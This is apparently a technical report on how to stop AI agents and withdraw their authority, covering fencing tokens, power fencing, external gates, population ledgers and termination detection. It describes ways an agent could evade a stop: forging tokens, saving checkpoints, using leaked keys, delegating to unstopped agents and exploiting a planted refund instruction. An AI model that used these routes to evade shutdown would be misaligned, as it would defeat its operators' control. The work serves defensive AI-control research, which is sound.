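Kleppmann (2016) describes the problem in an essay on distributed locks. A program obtains a lease on a file and then pauses, perhaps while its language runtime clears unused memory. During the pause, the lease expires, and a second program obtains a new lease and changes the file. The first program then resumes where it left off and writes its outdated version. HBase, a distributed database, used to have this bug.

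Checking the lease just before the write does not help, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Memory clearing has occasionally stopped programs for several minutes, and a slow disk or an overloaded processor can also pause them. A program that never pauses can still write late if the network delays its request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. The developers of etcd, a replicated store that other systems use for locks, publish two small programs that reproduce the fault.

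Agents can pause for much longer. A whole-machine snapshot, like those E2B makes, freezes every program, including any supervisor that enforces the lease. If the snapshot falls between a lease check and a payment request, the restored machine may send the request without checking the lease again, even a month later.

### Fencing tokens

Google's lock service, Chubby, lets servers reject requests from a program that has lost its lock, without depending on clocks (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). Every lock has a generation number that rises each time the lock passes from free to held. A program that holds the lock can ask for a *sequencer*, a short string containing the lock's name, its mode (exclusive or shared) and its generation number. The program sends the sequencer with its requests, and the receiving server rejects any request whose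 sequencer is no longer valid. Engineers now usually call this kind of generation number a *fencing token*.

Kleppmann's example shows how the numbers work:

1. Client 1 obtains the lease with token 33, then pauses until the lease has expired.
2. Client 2 obtains the lease with token 34.
3. Client 2 sends a write to the storage server with token 34. The server carries out the write and remembers 34 as the highest number so far.
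4. Client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33.
5. The server compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

The length of client 1's pause and the time on its clock make no difference. The lock service must never issue a lower token number after a higher one, so if several machines issue tokens, they have to agree on the sequence. Burrows found the change easy to make in existing systems. A program that writes to a file server needs two more statements and one more parameter.

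In the example, the server rejects token 33 only because client 2 has already used token 34. After a stop order, no client takes over from the agent, so no higher number arrives and a late request with token 33 would still succeed. The operator therefore has to send every service a new minimum token number, or the services have to look it up in the issuer's record.

Chubby also relies on well-behaved programs. Its locks are advisory, so a program can open a file without requesting the lock. Burrows rejected compulsory locks, partly because they would have required larger changes to the services they protect. An agent that resists a stop could omit its token or increase the token's number. Services must therefore refuse requests without a token, and the issuer must sign each token so that an agent cannot forge a higher one.

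Chubby offers a delay for servers that cannot check sequencers. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, no other client can claim the lock for a set time of up to one minute. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a 90-second network delay like GitHub's would last longer than that.

### Token numbers after the 02:00 stop

Suppose A, B, C and D all hold signed credentials with token 41, and the stop order at 02:00 raises the minimum token to 42. The payment service and the second provider's file storage receive the new minimum at 02:00:02, but the customer's server cannot receive it until the link returns at 04:00. All the credentials expire by 02:15.

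| Request arrives | Request, with token 41 unless stated | Who checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:01 | B orders a payment | Payment service, minimum still 41 | Accepted |
| 02:03 | B orders another payment | Payment service, minimum 42 | Refused |
| 02:05 | C changes a file on the customer's server | Customer's server, minimum still 41 | Accepted |
| 02:10 | D resumes after a pause and writes to the file storage | File storage, minimum 42 | Refused |
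| 02:12 | D posts a message on a public website, with no token | Nobody | Accepted |
| 02:16 | C changes another file on the customer's server | Customer's server, credential expired | Refused |
| 04:00 | C's payment request from 02:06 arrives at last | Payment service, minimum 42 | Refused |

The token takes effect within seconds at every service that the new minimum can reach. It cannot reach the customer's server, which accepts everything C sends from 02:00 until the expiry time at 02:15. Agents that the operator authorises after the stop receive token 42 and can use all these services normally.

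If the 03:00 job uses the old credential, the services that check it will refuse the job's requests too. The queued payment will still go through unless the payment service checks the credential again when it takes the payment off the queue.

### Cutting the power to a suspect machine

Some resources cannot compare tokens. For these, engineers who run clusters (groups of machines that can take over each other's work) have a blunter method, which is to fence the whole machine. The manual for Pacemaker, a cluster manager, defines fencing as the ability to make a machine unable to run services even when it does not respond to commands. The most common way is to cut the machine's power, which engineers call STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

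Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* explains that an unresponsive machine may still be using the data. A cluster therefore cuts the machine's power before starting a replacement. The cluster can also leave the machine on and block its access to the resources it uses. The Linux vendor SUSE gives the example of changing a storage switch so that the machine can't reach its disks.

Pacemaker's manual sets conditions for the device that cuts off a machine. The device must not rely on the cluster's own network, which may itself have failed. At least one device for each machine must have a separate power supply. No device may depend on the machine it cuts off working properly, so a script that logs in to that machine and runs a shutdown command is acceptable only for testing. Many stop buttons for agents would fail this last condition, because they send a request to the software they are supposed to stop.

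Cutting the power stops an agent's computation as well as its effects, but an operator can do this only to machines whose power it can control. In the example, the second provider controls the power for B and D, and no remote command can reach C's machine during the partition. A *watchdog* is a timer that resets the machine unless software keeps restarting the countdown, so it works without a command. SUSE documents a set-up that uses only a watchdog for fencing.

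Resetting a machine may not be enough, because the agent may start again when the machine does. The machine has to stay off or check for a stop order at startup, as a recovery service must. Access to the fencing devices must also be restricted. By default, Pacemaker lets any machine in the cluster operate any fencing device, so an agent with administrator rights on one machine might be able to cut the power to the issuer.

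### Reference monitors

Tokens require every service to do its own checking. An operator can instead put one check between the agent and everything it can act on. Computer scientists call such a check a *reference monitor*, an idea that goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson. A reference monitor must examine every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Zhu and Wang's proofs also depend on the first requirement, called complete mediation.

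Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, list four properties that such a check needs when an AI system might try to get around it:

- It runs in a separate process, whose code and settings the agent cannot change.
- It lies on the only path between the agent and its actions.
- If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the action does not happen, and the agent cannot start without it.
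- It records every permitted action in a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key that the checking process does not hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel compare several current products and find that most lack the second property, because the agent's own software has to call the check. An agent that takes a different route to the same action bypasses the check. The stop controls built into agent frameworks have a similar weakness, since they depend on the software that is supposed to stop.

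### Actions that go ahead during a pause or after a cancellation

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan turns the ordinary meaning of "stop" into four testable rules:

- While a run is waiting for approval, none of the actions that need approval takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- After a resume, no action takes place twice.
- Once the software reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action of that run takes place.

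Khan tested six frameworks with small scripted workflows that used no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. All six broke at least one of the rules.

| Framework | Another action goes ahead while an approval is pending | An action from earlier in the same step repeats after a resume | An action lands after cancellation | An action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
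| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No; it rejects the unsafe set-up |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure in the first column occurs when an agent runs actions in parallel. If an agent asks in one step to issue a refund and send an email, the framework pauses the branch that is waiting for approval, but the other branch keeps running. By the time a person can click "reject", the other action has already happened. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 that came later did. In one demonstration, a real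 web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

The late actions after cancellation had a different cause. In the Python frameworks, the tool was running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt. LangGraph stopped the same tool cleanly when the tool ran in the main event loop. An operator who sees "cancelled" therefore needs to know how each tool runs to tell whether it has stopped.

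Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that were likely to cause the first failure. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened every time a model requested the consequential action together with another one. Khan points out that LangGraph's scheduling makes this almost inevitable, so the failure rate depends on how often models combine their requests.

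The 18% average comes from tasks Khan chose, so it is not an estimate for ordinary work. On a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, none of 71 batches containing a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put several consequential actions into 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may combine requests more or less often, but the fault in the frameworks is the same whichever model is used, and an attacker can exploit it. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs.

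### An external gate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. A short wrapper around each tool asks the gate for permission and carries out the action only if the gate releases it. Each request names the run, identifies the action and states whether it needs approval. The gate applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
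3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Because cancellation comes first, an approval that arrives after the stop cannot release an action. A forgotten thread can keep working, but the gate blocks its action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action went ahead during a pause. The gate also blocked every violation in the scripted tests on all six frameworks.

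The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate actions. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds and the maximum was 3.3, while a typical episode took over half a minute. If the gate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that a crash cannot erase a cancellation, the delay rises to roughly 7–11 milliseconds. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in a large program that needs one is probably more work.

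Khan also verified the rules formally. One proof covers the basic logic, and another extends the safety properties to any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a small case with concurrent requests found no violation in about 75 million states. A separate tool explored the possible orderings of competing threads in the actual code. This work and the random tests exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs apply to a model of the rules, and the evidence that the program matches the model comes from testing, where the two never differed in 12 million random operations.

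None of this helps if an action bypasses the gate, which can happen when a developer forgets a single wrapper. Khan therefore also tested ways for the operating system to prevent this. In one, the tools ran in a closed network where the gate was the only reachable address. A tool without a wrapper got an error when it tried to connect elsewhere, so the developer would notice the mistake. Network limits do not cover files, messages between programs on the same machine, or shared memory. A test tool got out through all three of these routes, but an extra filter blocked them all.

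These protections need Linux. The closed-network tests used scripts in place of language models, but a real agent also needs a connection to its model. The operator has to allow that connection without giving the agent access to anything else.

If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the action. In the running example, if all of C's tools had to go through a gate on the operator's side, C could not change anything on the customer's server from 02:00 to 04:00. Like any check that needs a connection, the gate would also halt agents that nobody had ordered to stop.

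SoundGate cannot recall an action it has already released. In an action with several stages, such as a payment, a person might approve the authorisation and later reject the collection of the money. The authorisation then remains in place until someone reverses it. The gate can check that an approval came from someone with the right secret key, but not whether that person was careless or under pressure.

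### Permitted autonomy set to zero

Dobrin and Chmiel built a gate with their four properties, called the Unfireable Safety Kernel, and tested it on a system that was trying to escape. The system was a world model (a program that represents how its environment behaves) rather than a language-model agent, and it could rewrite parts of itself. The researchers ran it in an exact replica of the production environment and gave it the goal of changing its own safety controls. It needed the kernel's approval before each change.

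With full autonomy, the system attempted 1,000 changes. The kernel permitted 296 harmless ones and refused all 704 that targeted the safety controls. The operator triggers a stop by lowering the permitted autonomy to zero. At that setting, the kernel refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. This kind of stop works without identifying dangerous requests, because the kernel refuses every request that passes through it.

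In a separate series of tests, all 6,240 attacks on the permission check, such as forged or replayed approvals, failed. Dobrin and Chmiel caution that the tests show resistance to the kinds of attack they tried but do not rule out other successful attacks. They also note that the results cover only the kernel's decisions, because they did not confirm that permitted changes took lasting effect. The tests assumed that the system could not read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the program that stores the kernel's policies. No outside team has yet attacked a live installation.

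The machine-checked proof covers only the function that decides whether to send a request to the kernel after earlier failures. That function has just twelve possible combinations of inputs. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the signatures, the log and the policy rules but did not prove them correct. The 300 refusals are good evidence that the switch works as designed, but it is still unknown how hard it would be for a capable agent to find a way around the kernel.

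### What a blocked copy can still do

At 02:30 in the running example, D may still be running at the second provider while every service that checks tokens refuses its requests. It can continue to plan, use computing time and read any data it can reach without a check. SoundGate deliberately leaves reading unchecked because it controls only actions with consequences.

D can also save itself by writing a checkpoint to the local disk, which doesn't require permission from the payment service. Whoever later loads that checkpoint gets the agent back with everything it learned after 02:00. The filters Khan tested can block such writes, but only on machines that have them installed.

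D can still use systems that do not check tokens, such as the public website at 02:12 or a server that an agent has broken into. D could also ask another agent to act for it. If nobody has stopped that agent, its requests would carry a valid token, so neither the payment service nor a gate would block them. Dobrin and Chmiel leave escapes that involve several agents to a separate analysis.

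## Withdrawing authority from forked, restored and delegated copies

When A, B, C and D all hold token 41, raising the minimum above 41 disables all four. Usually, though, each agent has its own credential, and an agent that starts a helper obtains a separate one for it. Suppose the operator revokes A's credential at 02:00, while D's machine at the second provider is offline. When the machine comes back at 02:30, D's credential has expired, so D requests a new one. The issuer finds no order against D and grants the request, because D's entry doesn't record that its right to act came from A through B.

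Revoking a credential invalidates only that credential, not the authority derived from it. To invalidate the derived authority too, someone has to record who got authority from whom, and services have to check that record when an agent acts. Operating system designers worked on the same problem fifty years ago.

### Revocable capabilities

A *capability* is an unforgeable token that names an object, such as a file, and lists what its holder may do with it. The holder can copy the token and pass it on. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974) examines the conflict between letting holders share capabilities freely and revoking them later. A program that lends a plain copy to another program cannot get it back, because the borrower may have made more copies. Searching the borrower's memory is unreliable while the borrower is running, and some copies may already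 be elsewhere. The owner could change the object's internal name to make every outstanding capability for it useless, but innocent holders would also lose access.

The remedy is for the lender to put its own capability in an intermediary, a small *link* that it controls, and give the borrower a capability for the link. The system follows the link at every access. Destroying the link disables every copy that leads through it, so the lender does not need to know where the copies are. A borrower who lends the object on adds another link, forming a chain. The last holder has only the privileges that every link in its chain allows, and each lender can narrow or withdraw whatever passes through its own link.

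This requires an extra lookup for each link. The lender must also decide early, because it cannot make a plain copy revocable after handing it over. Redell recommended a revocable capability whenever the lender had any doubt about the recipient. By that advice, A should give B only a reference that stops working when A's authority ends, and never A's own key to the payment service.

### Orphaned computations

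Revoking a capability blocks access but leaves the borrower running. Researchers working on *remote procedure calls*, in which a program has another machine do part of its work, also wanted to end leftover work. If the calling machine crashes, the other machine may continue running an *orphan*, a job whose result nobody is waiting for.

*Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) gives an algorithm for exterminating orphans, which are jobs still running on behalf of a machine that has crashed. Each machine records which machines have called it and which machines it has called, in storage that survives a crash. When a machine recovers from a crash, it tells each machine it had called to kill the orphans there. Those machines pass the order on to any machines the orphans had called, and so on. The recovering machine then informs the machines that had called it. The method adds almost no work during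 normal operation, because a machine usually has to update its records only the first time it calls, or is called by, another machine.

In the running example, the order would go from A's machine to B's, then to D's. If D's machine is down or the network is partitioned, the recovery cannot finish. Nelson therefore adds an expiry time that each remote job inherits from its caller, much like the rule that no lease may outlast its parent's. A machine tries extermination first and waits for the expiry only if that fails, so expiry times can be long enough that they rarely kill a legitimate job before it finishes.

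*Orphan Detection in the Argus System* (Walker, 1984) describes an algorithm for Argus, a programming language and system from MIT, in which machines attach information about orphans to the ordinary messages they exchange. The information arrives in time to stop an orphan from reading inconsistent data, and the algorithm never mistakes a legitimate job for an orphan. But it would add an impractical amount of data to the messages. Walker reduced the amount by giving jobs deadlines that the system can extend, so that machines can eventually drop old entries.

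With this method, D's machine would get notice of the stop in the first message it received from any machine that already had the notice. But a machine that receives no messages gets no notice, and both algorithms rely on the machine running the orphan to kill it. They were designed for crashes, and an agent that controls its machine can ignore them.

### Two approved successors with twice the budget

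Agents that rewrite their own code or start copies of themselves create another problem, which Zhu and Wang illustrate in their paper on self-modifying agents. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and run as one copy in production. It produces two candidate successors, each with harmless changes. A reviewer compares each candidate with the original, finds that it stays within the same limits, and gives it the original's permissions. Each approval looks correct, but together the two successors can now spend 200 units and run as two copies.

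Successors can also combine their permissions. If one keeps the right to read confidential data and another keeps the right to send messages outside the company, together they can leak the data, although nobody authorised either to do so. A reviewer who checks each successor separately will miss this, because the violation comes from what the whole population can do.

### The population ledger

The proposed solution is a ledger outside the agents' control that records each version or copy of an agent as a separate *generation*. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the generation's code and settings, a serial number that the ledger never reuses, the generation's single parent, a mark for each of its ancestors, and the authority it currently holds. A program called a *broker* controls access to the protected services. For each request, it checks the ledger and deducts from the budget in one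 indivisible step.

The central rule for budgets is

amount spent so far + unspent budgets of all active generations ≤ lifetime grant.

A separate ceiling limits the combined total that the active generations can hold at any one time, and it still applies if the operator later issues a new grant.

To *replace* one generation with another, the ledger goes through four steps:

1. It registers the candidate, which has no authority yet.
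2. It records an approval of that exact candidate from a certifier whom the candidate's proposer does not control.
3. It reserves the predecessor's unspent authority. From then on, the predecessor cannot begin any new effect.
4. In a single transaction, it disables the predecessor and activates the successor.

If the original agent has spent 90 of its 100 units, the successor can have at most 10. A crash during the fourth step leaves either the old or the new generation active, but not both. A crash just before that step could leave the predecessor unable to act until someone intervenes, because the prototype has no timer to release an abandoned reservation.

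At a *fork*, the ledger disables the predecessor and activates two or more children together. The children's combined budgets cannot exceed what the predecessor had left. If the predecessor had spent 25 of 100 units, for example, one child could receive 40 and the other 35. In the prototype, each kind of permission can go to only one child, so a fork cannot produce two agents that both make payments.

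A *cut* disables a generation and all its descendants. Each child inherits its parent's marks and adds its own:

marks(child) = marks(parent) ∪ {the child's own mark}.

The ledger keeps a permanent set of cut marks, and the broker refuses any new request from a generation that carries one of them. Adding one mark to the set therefore disables descendants at any depth. The operator does not have to find or message them, because the broker will refuse even an offline descendant's next request. An ordinary replacement disables the predecessor without cutting its mark, because cutting it would also remove the successor's authority.

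Under the rule for *restores*, an agent restarted from a checkpoint is a new generation, even if every byte matches the old one. It needs a new approval and can receive only the authority the current generation has left. ACRFence compares a restored agent's actions with a log, whereas under this rule the agent starts with no authority. Once the operator has cut the lineage, an ordinary restore cannot get any authority. An independent authority can issue a fresh grant, but only when no generation in the population is still active.

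### What the ledger assumes, and how it performed

Zhu and Wang prove that no population can exceed its grant and that no descendant can start a new effect after a cut. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, the first of which is complete mediation. Several others would be hard to meet in practice:

- *Every generation has its true parent on record before it receives authority.* If D's entry did not lead back to A, a cut at A would miss it.
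- *The ledger never goes back to an earlier state.* An administrator who restored the ledger itself from yesterday's backup could erase a cut.
- *The ledger puts all changes and requests in one order,* as the issuer of leases must.
- *The description of each effect keeps every detail that the rules depend on.* A broker that sees only "payment, 50 units" cannot enforce a rule about recipients.

The tests used 32 scenarios, 14 of them legitimate and 18 not. The researchers compared the ledger with simplified versions of four other rules.

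| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept requests while the agent's session lasts | 14 | Accepts all 18 violations |
| Require a new grant after any change to the agent | 18 | Refuses all 14 legitimate cases |
| Check each successor against its parent's limits | 29 | Misses duplicated authority and two cases of inherited authority |
| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 | Misses nine cases, including restores and overlapping handovers |
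| Population ledger | 32 | None |

Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the simplified rules, so the scores show which gaps exist but don't measure how often they matter. The third rule handled 29 cases correctly but would still let an agent double its budget.

The ledger made the same decisions through two interfaces, 64 in all. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records and rejected all 28 that the researchers had altered. When they killed the program at 16 points during a replacement, it recovered to the state before the change 12 times and to the state after it 4 times. In each of 32 orderings of two competing successors, exactly one won.

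Two further tests used existing software: OurArk, whose agents produce versioned descendants, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that can edit its own code. In both, the broker accepted a request from the new generation and refused the same request from the old one. The researchers supplied the Darwin Gödel Machine's code change themselves. Their prototype does not verify callers' signatures, and the crash tests covered one set of files, not a ledger spread over several machines. The tests support the logic well, but a working deployment would need parts they did not cover.

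### Workers with authority from two sources

The ledger gives each generation one parent, but in many workflows several agents share a worker. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one parent.

Suppose the operator has authorised A and an unrelated agent, E. Both delegate work to a shared worker, W, which has a helper, H. Authority then flows along five links: operator → A, operator → E, A → W, E → W and W → H. VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, lets an operator withdraw a single link. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain connects it to the operator. If reach(G) is the set of agents that such chains connect in the graph G, withdrawing a link e removes authority from

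reach(G) − reach(G without e).

A computer can find this set by tracing the graph twice, once with the link and once without it. A simpler method is to disable everything below the withdrawn link.

| Withdrawn | Agents disabled by cutting the whole subtree | Agents that really lose their last source |
|---|---|---|
| operator → A | A, W, H | A |
| A → W | W, H | None |
| W → H | H | H |
| A → W and E → W together | W, H | W, H |

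If the operator stops A by cutting the subtree, W and H also stop, along with E's legitimate work. Letting W keep all its permissions causes the opposite error. If only A had given W the right to make payments, and E had given it only the right to read invoices, a service that checks just whether W is still active would accept W's payments, and A's authority would remain in use after the stop. The calculation therefore has to be separate for each permission, so that W can keep reading invoices but can no longer pay them.

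Even then, if A and E had both given W the right to make payments, W could finish A's half-done job using E's permission. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. A stop order needs such a rule because it covers the work A delegated as well as A itself. One possibility is to register W twice in the population ledger, once under A and once under E, and make each request use one of the two identities. A dishonest W could still pass off A's job as E's, but it would have to use E's budget and stay within E's permissions.

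The last row of the table shows a case that software gets wrong if it handles withdrawals one at a time. Removing either A → W or E → W alone disables no agents, because W still has authority through the other link. A program that calculates the two results separately and combines them will therefore leave W active with no source of authority. In simulations with 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawn links, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

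Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of LangGraph workflows and inputs, 20 times each. An agent with several parents appeared in 13 of the 25, and 8 involved sharing between organisations. The researchers then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of single links. Cutting the subtree disabled exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them. Cutting only within the organisation that withdrew the link was right in 49.0%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another source, VERA kept the agent active every time and the subtree method disabled it every time. VERA's perfect score follows from its definition, so the other methods' errors are more informative. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors occur in real companies.

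Services can check a withdrawal without contacting a central authority. The organisation that delegates signs each link, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the links the agent has accepted. A false claim that W has lost its last source would fail because it would require omitting E's link from that list. Checking the proof for 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a service does this once per update, not at every request. VERA does not deliver the updates, so a service will continue to accept the agent until it receives the withdrawal.

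### A copy that D starts after the stop

Suppose A began with 100 units and no agent has spent any by 02:00. In the population ledger, a fork ends the parent, so an agent that starts a helper and keeps working becomes a new generation itself.

| Event | Ledger disables | Ledger activates |
|---|---|---|
| A starts B | A1 | A2 with 70 units, B1 with 30 |
| A starts C | A2 | A3 with 40 units, C1 with 30 |
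| B starts D | B1 | B2 with 15 units, D1 with 15 |

At 02:00 the active generations are A3, B2, C1 and D1, with 100 units between them. An operator who cuts A3, the running generation, stops only A. The other three descend from A1, so the operator has to cut A1 to stop them as well. Few operators would think of this, so a stop button should find the earliest generation the order covers.

D's machine comes back online at 02:30, and D starts a copy of itself. If D tries to register the copy, the ledger rejects the registration because D1 carries A1's mark. If D skips registration and shares its own credentials with the copy, the broker treats the copy's requests as D1's and rejects them too. If D had made the unregistered copy at 01:30, D and the copy could both have acted until 02:00, but they would have shared D1's 15 units.

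The result here is the same under VERA. Each agent has only one source of authority, so withdrawing the operator's link to A removes authority from all four, and D has none left to pass to its copy. A cascade confined to the operator's own systems would have stopped at A, because B, C and D run elsewhere. If the second provider had separately allowed D to tidy its storage, D would keep only that permission and could pass it on.

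The two methods differ for C, which the partition cuts off until 04:00. The customer's server cannot check C's requests, so under the ledger's rules it must refuse them from 02:00. With VERA, the server has not received the withdrawal, so it accepts C's requests until the credentials expire at 02:15. Zhu and Wang suggest that heartbeat-bound credentials could carry out a cut where their timing assumptions hold, which would put C's cut-off between 02:00 and 02:15.

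### Authority that never came from the operator

Suppose that at 01:40 D found a customer's cloud key in a log file. The cloud provider issued that key to the customer and has no record of A. Requests made with the key carry no ancestor's mark and belong to no chain of delegation, so neither a cut nor a withdrawn link affects them. Only the customer or the cloud provider can cancel the key, and they will do so only if somebody tells them D has it.

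Similarly, if D has been paid for work and controls the account, it can rent a server and buy access to another model without using any permission the operator gave it. The ledger cannot freeze that account, though the company that holds it may be able to. To deal with leaked keys, the operator needs a record of what each agent has read, and then has to ask the issuer of each exposed key to replace it.

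## Confirming that nothing can still act

After refusing renewals, raising the minimum token and cutting A's lineage, the operator still has to check whether the stop worked. Asking each agent in turn whether it is idle isn't enough, because a message in transit can restart an agent that has already answered. Suppose the operator asks B at 02:10:00, and B truthfully answers that it is idle. At 02:10:01, D finishes a task, sends B the result and goes idle. The operator asks D at 02:10:02, and D also truthfully answers that it is idle. The result reaches B at 02:10:03, and B starts working again.

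Matocha and Camp (1998), in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*, give the full condition for the work to have ended: every process is idle and no message is in transit. Checking this condition is called *termination detection*. The test is exact as long as only working processes send messages and only an incoming message can wake an idle process. A consistent snapshot can check this because it records messages in transit, but some methods that only keep counts have less overhead.

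### Debts in a tree of agents

Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, deal with work that starts at one process and spreads to others. The receiver of each message must send one *signal* back to the sender. Each process keeps two counters, one for the signals it still has to send and one for the signals it is waiting for. It can send most signals at any time, but its last signal must be the one for the message that first activated it, sent only when it has finished its work and is waiting for no signals.

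The table follows the four agents through an ordinary job. Each cell gives the signals owed, then the signals awaited.

| Event | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator starts A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A gives work to B and C | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B gives work to D | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D sends B a partial result | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B repays that message at once | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
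| D finishes and signals B | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B finishes and signals A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C finishes and signals A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A finishes and signals the operator | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each process has one signal that it returns last, and these outstanding signals link the processes in a tree with the operator at its root. A process can leave the tree only when it is awaiting no signals, so it never leaves while other processes are below it. When A leaves, the tree is empty and, according to Dijkstra and Scholten, the whole system has stopped. The method uses one signal per message, and Matocha and Camp class it as optimal in the number of messages.

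This method is harder to use for a shutdown than for an ordinary job, because a shutdown can kill the agents that hold the counters. During the partition, C's signal cannot reach A, so A keeps waiting and the operator correctly gets no all-clear. But if the operator kills A at 02:01, A's counters are lost and B has no agent to signal. The operator would therefore have to keep the counters outside the agents, for instance in the supervisors that enforce their leases.

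### Counting messages without a root

Agents that several people started separately do not form a single tree. *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) presents methods for such systems that count messages and work even if messages arrive out of order. In the simplest version, each process counts the messages it has sent and received, and a collector visits every process and adds up the counts.

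One round of visits is not enough, because the totals can match by accident. Suppose the group consists of X, Y and Z, and Z has sent X a message that is still in transit when the round begins.

1. The collector visits X, which is idle and has sent 0 and received 0.
2. Z's message reaches X. X wakes, sends one message to Y and one to Z, and goes idle.
3. Y receives its message and goes idle. The collector visits Y, which has sent 0 and received 1.
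4. The collector visits Z, which is idle and has sent 1 and received 0.

The collector has found three idle processes, one message sent and one received. The processes have actually sent three messages and received two, and the message from X to Z will soon wake Z. The totals matched because the collector counted the sending of one message and the receipt of another.

The remedy is a second round that starts after the first has ended. The work is over if every process was idle when visited and the number received in the first round equals the number sent in the second. To see why, let R and S be the true totals received and sent at the moment the first round ends. Counts never fall, and no process can receive a message before another has sent it, so

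received in round one ≤ R ≤ S ≤ sent in round two.

If the first round's count of received messages equals the second round's count of sent messages, the counts between them are equal too. In that case, no message was in transit when the first round ended, and none had woken a process since the collector visited it. In the example, the collector counts three sent messages in the second round but counted only one received message in the first, so it has to continue.

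### Participants that crash or come back

Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026), in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, extend message counting to systems in which machines crash. A token carrying the counts travels round a ring of processes. If a process crashes, the others discard their counts of messages exchanged with it and issue a new token. This takes one extra message per crash. Such algorithms are easy to get wrong. An automated search of possible runs exposed a subtle bug in the researchers' own earlier version, and they also found an omission in another published improvement that could lead to a false announcement of termination.

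The algorithm assumes that processes never mistake a slow machine for a crashed one. This requires a known limit on network delays, which the partition violates. The algorithm also assumes that a crashed process never returns, but a process can be restored from a checkpoint.

Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal (2006) prove in *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* that no algorithm can reliably detect termination if crashed processes may recover and continue. A process that crashed mid-task counts as finished only if it will never recover. At 02:30, a process that will recover at 03:00 looks the same as one that never will, so a correct detector would have to predict the future. They also offer a weaker detector that may announce termination and retract the announcement a limited number of times, provided that every process eventually either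 stays up or stays down.

An announcement that may be retracted is of little use as a guarantee. But the theorem does not consider that an operator can forbid the return, at least through recovery services that check for a stop order.

### Idle processes and live authority

Even a perfect termination detector would give the wrong answer for the running example, because the 03:00 job and the queued payment can both go ahead without a message from an agent. A delegated credential can also sit unused for days before a program uses it. The opposite error is possible too, because a shared worker may be busy with another customer's job long after A's work has ended.

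Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether the stopped agent's authority can still cause an effect, whatever the processes are doing. They call the condition *root-scoped quiescence*, where the *root* is the original grant from which the agents' authority derives. Their protocol has five main parts:

1. *Retire the authority.* In a single transaction, a ledger retires the grant and freezes two lists, one of the providers and channels that the grant can reach and one of the handoffs already under way between them. From then on nobody can issue or extend authority under the grant.
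2. *Fence each provider.* Every service that can carry out effects puts up its own barrier and refuses later requests under the retired grant. It issues a signed receipt for each request that it accepted before the barrier and that was still open at the stop or arrived after it.
3. *List everything that can carry authority.* The list includes credentials, tasks, child processes, queued messages, timers, reservations and automatic retries. Each item must be finished, blocked, covered by a receipt, or moved to a separate grant that is sufficient without the retired one.
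4. *Match every handoff.* Each handoff has a unique identifier, one record of its sending and one final outcome: a listed item accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
5. *Combine the reports.* Each provider signs a report, and a verifier derives one answer from all of them.

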